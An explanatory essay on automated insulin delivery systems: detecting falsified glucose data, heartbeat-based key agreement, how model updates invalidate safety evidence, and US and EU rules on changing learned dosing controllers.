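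Illness can break the learned relation without any attack. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, some beats are too weak to produce a pulse at the finger, so the ECG and the pulse sensor disagree even though both work. The same can happen with insulin if, for example, the detector has learned that six units lower a wearer's glucose by 240 mg/dL, and a course of steroids then raises insulin need by 70%, the average in the prednisone study. Six units now lower glucose by only 240 / 1.7 = 141 mg/dL, so the readings are 99 mg/dL higher than expected. An attacker who added 99 mg/dL to a healthy wearer's readings would produce the same gap. The ill wearer needs more insulin, but more insulin could kill the healthy one. The detector can identify the change but not its cause, so a finger-prick test is needed to tell the two cases apart.

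Nearly all of the detector's alarms would come from causes other than attacks. Suppose a wearer is ill ten days a year, and the detector flags half of those days and 1% of healthy days, or about 8.6 days a year in total. If one wearer in 100,000 is attacked each year and the detector catches 95% of attacks, about one flag in 900,000 would be a real attack. The attack rate is a guess, but it would have to be about 900,000 times higher, or nine attacks per wearer a year, for even half the flags to be real attacks. The detector is arguably more useful for finding illness and failing sensors, which Niu and Lam count as a second benefit of this kind of monitoring.

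An attacker who imitates the relation is harder to detect. In the earlier calculation, exercise that raises insulin sensitivity by 30% makes six units of insulin lower glucose by an extra 72 mg/dL. A detector that accepts such days as normal must also accept a false shift of the same size, so a wearer whose glucose varies a lot gets less protection. The defence works best when the attacker controls only one signal. Someone who controls the phone may be able to change the glucose, insulin and meal records together and keep them consistent.

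Over years of use, the detector also has to relearn the relation as the patient changes, or it will keep raising false alarms during puberty. But if it learns from recent data, it also learns from any false data, and a slow enough manipulation becomes part of its baseline. Occasional blood tests that don't pass through the phone would provide a fixed point of comparison.

### Secret keys from the heartbeat

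Some of the same researchers proposed using body signals for encryption as well. In their scheme, physiological-signal-based key agreement (PSKA), two sensors on one body measure the same signal and derive a shared secret key from it. A device that isn't on the body should not be able to derive the key. The key changes as the heart rate changes, and nobody has to type in a password.

The scheme depends on the heartbeat signal being secret, but it is only partly so. A video camera can estimate pulse from slight changes in skin colour, though deriving a key would take much more precise timing. An irregular rhythm or a loose sensor could also stop two legitimate devices from agreeing on a key. Ngabonziza and colleagues now suggest replacing the measured signal at one end with a synthetic one from a model of the patient. That model would also need protection, because part of it, the shape of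 the beat, is supposed to stay almost the same for life and could not be changed like a password if stolen. Even a perfect key would protect only messages, so it would not help with a false reading.

### What the law requires after release

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a connected device to give the FDA, before sale, a plan to monitor for and address new weaknesses, its processes for supplying updates, and a list of the device's software components. *Safeguard Medical Devices* (Thornell, 2023) explains that the FDA can refuse applications that lack these, and began to use that power on 1 October 2023. It adds that the requirement doesn't cover the millions of devices already in use. For those devices, the FDA's guidance on security after release lets makers fix weaknesses without new approval as long as the fix doesn't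 change what the device fundamentally does, according to Ngabonziza and colleagues. Changes to a learned dosing model can raise a different approval question.

The European Union relies mainly on its Medical Devices Regulation, which requires makers to monitor their devices throughout their lifetime and report serious incidents. Niu and Lam interpret the regulation's general safety requirements to mean that a device must not fail because of an attack, though no provision is labelled "cybersecurity". The official guidance, MDCG 2019-16, explains how to meet the requirements but is more general than the FDA's guidance. A separate directive, NIS 2, covers the security of critical infrastructure, and member states apply it in different ways.

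Niu and Lam also list the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products in general. The act excludes products that fall under the Medical Devices Regulation, so it doesn't apply to insulin pumps. It does apply to phones, and from December 2027 it will require manufacturers to provide security updates for new phones, normally for at least five years. A child who starts on an AID system at ten would still need several phones by early adulthood.

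Both systems leave the threat model largely to the maker, subject to the regulator's review. Niu and Lam object that neither gives independent assessors a formal way to determine how well a device resists or recovers from an attack. The Diabetes Technology Society, a non-profit, has written the DTSec standard to fill this gap. It sets security requirements for connected diabetes devices and provides for independent testing against them. A certificate from such a test would need an expiry date, or the device would at least need retesting whenever researchers publish a weakness in one of its parts.

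## What happens to the evidence when the system is updated?

A device also needs retesting when its own maker changes it. An AID system can change in four main ways. A clinician or wearer can tune its settings, such as the glucose target. The software can re-fit its model to one patient. The maker can release a new model for everyone, or put new software or hardware around a model that stays the same. Each change undermines different evidence:

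| Change | What stays valid | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New settings | proofs and simulations that already covered the new values | anything that assumed the old values, including thresholds tied to them |
| Model re-fitted to one patient | proofs about the surrounding code, and dose limits that this code enforces | proofs about the model, simulations of this patient, monitor thresholds and forecast bands |
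| New model for all patients | the same code proofs and dose limits | proofs about the model, simulations of the whole virtual population, searches for failures, all thresholds |
| New software or hardware, same model | proofs about the model alone | proofs about the changed code, simulations with the new sensor or pump, sensor-dependent thresholds, battery tests, the threat model |

A proof about the whole loop depends on every part of it, so changing any part can invalidate the proof unless it covered a range that includes the new version.

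Even a change of settings can affect safety. MiniMed's SmartGuard algorithm lets the wearer choose a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. The active insulin time, which is how long the software assumes a dose keeps working, can be set from two to eight hours. The FDA's (2025) clearance document for SmartGuard includes 88-day simulations, reported by Medtronic, of all three targets with active insulin times of two, three and four hours. A target of 100 with two hours gave the most time in range (81.8%) but also the most time below 70 mg/dL (2.3%). With a target of 120 and four hours, the figures were 76% and 1%.

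Average time below 54 mg/dL stayed under the recommended 1% in every age group for five of the nine combinations. Medtronic makes no such claim for the other four, so at least one age group probably exceeded the limit in each. The simulations covered settings only up to four hours, although wearers can choose up to eight. Longer settings make the software more cautious about further doses, so the untested ones probably matter more for high glucose than for low.

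Medtronic also reused evidence from one piece of hardware for another. Participants in its clinical study wore one model of glucose sensor, and Medtronic used simulation to argue that the algorithm would perform equally well with a second. For a related feature that stops insulin before a predicted low, it relied on studies with two older pump systems, because the feature itself had not changed. In one of these studies, researchers tried to lower the glucose of 71 people and succeeded in 69, of whom 42 avoided hypoglycaemia. Reusing this result is reasonable, but the result partly reflects the older system's sensor, because the feature acts on the sensor's readings.

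### The work of checking every re-fit

Every re-fitted neural network needs new proofs. Malhotra and colleagues propose storing the proofs, properties and models with each version of the code and redoing only the proofs that a change invalidates. That would save a lot of work if engineers have recorded which parts of the system each proof depends on.

Personal models would still require many proofs. Suppose the software re-fits a small glucose predictor every week for 100,000 wearers, which produces 5.2 million new versions a year. If each version needs proofs of eight properties, at two minutes per proof, about 158 computers would have to run all year. If each version instead took 16 days, like the slowest proof by Bagheri and colleagues, about 228,000 computers would have to run all year.

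A monitor may also need new thresholds after the model is re-fitted. Zhou and colleagues' monitor missed far more hazards when it used thresholds from another patient, and thresholds set for the old model could fail in the same way. A conformal forecast band needs forecast errors from the new model. At one forecast every five minutes, collecting 999 errors takes about three and a half days, though engineers can get them sooner by running the new model on recorded data.

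### To adapt or stay fixed

The evidence from testing a fixed model continues to apply to it, but the model gradually stops fitting the patient. The CLOuD participants' insulin need roughly doubled in a year, so a model fitted in their first months and never updated would have been badly wrong by the end of that year. An adapting model can follow such a change, but as it adapts it differs more from the version that engineers tested.

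This dilemma is less severe if engineers test the adaptation rule instead of one fitted model, because the rule can stay fixed. Medtronic says SmartGuard continually adapts to each person's changing insulin requirements. The algorithm needs at least two days of total insulin use and five hours of delivery history before it starts. The study behind its clearance tested the algorithm for about 120 days while it adapted, and 212 people completed the study. Time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4% among participants aged 7 to 17, and from 66.5% to 80.2% among adults.

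The study had no control group, and most participants had used a closed-loop system before. Those who switched from other makers' systems had to go without automation during the comparison period, so the figures probably overstate the gain over their usual treatment.

Four months is also too short to test adaptation to puberty or pregnancy. The study of Polish children described earlier provides better evidence, because the children spent three years on a system with this type of algorithm and kept most of their gain in time in range while their insulin doses rose. But neither study compared the algorithm with a version that had adaptation turned off, so the results don't show how much adaptation contributed.

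Outsiders also can't tell how far SmartGuard may move from its starting point. Medtronic's summary gives a permitted range of 8 to 250 units of insulin a day but no limits on the adaptation itself.

### Adaptation within proven limits

One compromise lets the controller adapt freely inside a range that engineers have verified in advance. The simple loop from the discussion of invariants shows what this costs. If each cycle closes a share g of the gap between glucose and its target, and a disturbance d then moves glucose, the loop stays within 40 mg/dL of the target as long as

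|1 − g| · 40 + |d| ≤ 40

The share g is the controller's strength multiplied by the patient's insulin sensitivity, and it starts at 0.3. For the 60-gram meal, which adds 6.7 mg/dL per cycle, the proof requires g to be between about 0.17 and 1.83. If the controller stays the same, sensitivity can therefore fall to 56% of its starting value before the proof fails.

Suppose the software can multiply the controller's strength by anything from 0.75 to 1.5. If engineers can't show whether the strength will rise or fall, the proof has to allow for the controller weakening just as the patient becomes less sensitive, so the proof fails once sensitivity drops below 74%. If they can show that the controller is at full strength whenever sensitivity is low, the proof covers a fall to 37%.

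Allowing the system to adapt weakens the proof unless engineers can also prove that it adapts in the right direction. A faulty sensor can push it the wrong way. The upper limit of 1.83 is far too high for a real insulin loop. Insulin acts slowly, so a controller that dosed to close the whole gap every five minutes would cause an overdose.

GlucOS limits the dose instead of the model, so a developer can replace its neural network without changing the three-hour limit on extra insulin. But that limit depends on the wearer's background insulin rate, which someone has to keep up to date.

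### Trying an update before everyone relies on it

Before a new model takes over, it can compute doses from the wearer's real readings while the old model continues to dose, and engineers can compare the two sets of doses. A week with 100 wearers gives about 200,000 pairs of doses. If the new model computes a dangerous dose once in 100,000 decisions, and these errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one appears during the week.

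This trial run tests individual decisions better than it tests control, because glucose responds only to the old model's doses. Suppose the new model would give one extra unit at 190 mg/dL. If it were in control, that unit would lower later readings, and the model would then give less. During the trial run, the extra unit is not delivered, so the readings stay high and the model may recommend it repeatedly. Engineers need a simulation, or a short supervised trial like the hotel trial of the neural controller, to find out how repeated small differences in dosing affect glucose over time.

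In a staged release, a small group receives the update first. If Tandem had kept version 2.7 of its phone app at 1% of users for the nine weeks before its recall figures, the same injury rate would have produced about two reports instead of 224. Two injuries might not have stood out, but fast-draining batteries in more than 800 pumps probably would have. The first stage should therefore track frequent early signs of trouble as well as injuries. Some wearers should also stay on the old version for comparison, because severe low blood sugar happens with any insulin treatment. However, if the update fixes a security weakness, users who wait for it remain exposed.

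If an update goes wrong, the maker can restore the previous version, but doing so becomes riskier with time. A model saved a year ago may be tuned to half the insulin a growing adolescent now needs, while a model saved a few weeks ago may give too much to a pregnant woman whose requirement has just fallen. A safer rollback would restore the old software but keep recent patient settings and the record of active insulin. Engineers have to test that combination in advance, because the old software may mishandle data saved by the new version.

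### Assurance cases that change with the device

An assurance case has to record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence so that people can tell which parts an update affects. Bagheri and colleagues note that FDA guidance suggests submitting such a case before sale. Their template for AID marks every point where the argument depends on a particular patient or population, such as the glucose thresholds and the training data. These marks show what to revisit when the wearer changes, but the template includes no procedure for making revisions.

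It also shows why written requirements need revision. As printed, one of its requirements is that the controller infuse additional insulin while glucose is below target. The researchers presumably meant the reverse, and a proof that the software met this requirement would be evidence that it is unsafe.

In 2018, Radu Calinescu and colleagues published ENTRUST, a software engineering method in which a system verifies each new configuration while it runs and adds the result to its assurance case. They evaluated it on an unmanned underwater vehicle and a currency-trading service. Models can predict fairly well how a new configuration will affect those systems, but predicting how one will affect a human body is much harder.

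The confidence in a revisable case can follow Bayes' rule. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that at most 1% of a wearer's forecasts are wrong by more than 15 mg/dL, and the alternative they fear is 3%. They then check 100 forecasts, spaced far enough apart to be roughly independent, and find four large errors. To keep the calculation simple, treat the two rates as exactly 1% and 3%. Four errors are then more likely at the higher rate by a factor of

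(0.03 / 0.01)⁴ · (0.97 / 0.99)⁹⁶ ≈ 11.4

The odds in favour of the claim fall from 19:1 to about 1.7:1, and confidence falls from 95% to about 62%. If the safety argument also needs a second, independent claim at 95%, confidence in both falls from 90% to 59%. The maker could decide in advance that a fall below 80% triggers a tighter dose limit and a review.

The result depends heavily on the starting 95% and the feared 3%, and both are matters of judgement. After a re-fit, the old errors no longer describe the model in use. But if the calculation returned to 95% after every re-fit, each update would erase the model's bad record. A cautious maker would start the new version at the old version's lower figure and raise it as new forecasts prove accurate.

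### What US rules let makers change

The FDA treats AID controllers as a separate type of device, which an FDA (2022) order defines as software that calculates doses and commands a connected pump. They are moderate-risk (class II) devices with special requirements that include clinical performance data, as Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* sets out. A maker usually gets clearance by showing that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Separate, non-binding FDA guidance from 2023 recommends how to design and test physiologic closed-loop devices in general, including what a device should do when it can't safely continue automatic control.

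A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects, and the FDA reviews all this in advance. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to write such plans for AI software. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, stress that some modifications still require a full submission.

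SmartGuard has such a plan, under which Medtronic may add new pumps and glucose sensors, and requalify existing ones, if they pass integration tests with acceptance criteria set in advance. The published summary of the plan lists no changes to the algorithm. The algorithm's adaptation to each wearer needs no plan because it is part of the design the FDA cleared.

The plan does not cover new groups of patients. Medtronic needed another clearance to add adults with type 2 diabetes, even though the technology was the same, and the FDA (2026) granted it in January. This requirement is sensible for long-term safety, because an unchanged algorithm can behave differently in a different body. But the rule applies to groups named on the label, so a wearer can change a great deal during puberty without triggering any review.

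Tandem's plan for Control-IQ+ is narrower still. According to the FDA (2025) clearance document, the plan lets Tandem update the labelling for compatible insulins once the FDA has cleared a suitable pump. Adding the faster-acting insulin Lyumjev took a new submission and a 13-week trial with 179 people, although Tandem did no new software testing. Rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis were lower in the trial than in a clinic registry, but all the participants were experienced Control-IQ users, so they may have been at lower risk from the start. The trial also covered only about 45 patient-years. Even with no severe events, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.07 events per patient-year.

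Diabeloop's DBLG2 algorithm also has a plan for new pumps and sensors, according to a company statement in Indian Pharma Post's *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2*. By contrast, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for the iLet dosing software records no authorised plan in 2023, and the FDA entry for the Omnipod 6 algorithm records none in June 2026. None of the plans whose contents are public lets a maker replace the dosing model without review.

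Waiting for FDA review may delay updates less than it seems. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 6 algorithm 56 days after receiving the submission, the type 2 version of SmartGuard after 58 and the Lyumjev change after 68. Two months is long for an urgent repair but short compared with the years over which a patient changes. However, DBLG2 took 249 days, and gathering the evidence adds to the wait. The trial for the Lyumjev change alone took longer than the review.

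The FDA has not settled its wider approach to AI devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing them throughout their lifecycle, including monitoring after release. In April 2026 an FDA official said the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. An FDA agenda lists that document on the B-list, its lower-priority group. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

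An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 addresses generative AI devices, including models that may keep changing after release. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that the discussion paper creates no requirements. Comments are open until 19 October. The paper would matter for insulin delivery only if manufacturers began using generative models in their controllers.

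### The European rules

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation is stricter about classification. It lists closed-loop systems as an example of class III, its highest-risk group, so an independent body has to assess an AID system before it can be sold. The maker also needs that body's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight for medical devices that contain AI and need such an independent assessment. A controller with a neural network would probably count as AI, while a fixed PID formula probably would not. The act has its own version of a change plan for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment under the act.

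These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Until August 2028, a maker updating a learned insulin controller in Europe has to satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which was not written for continuously learning systems.
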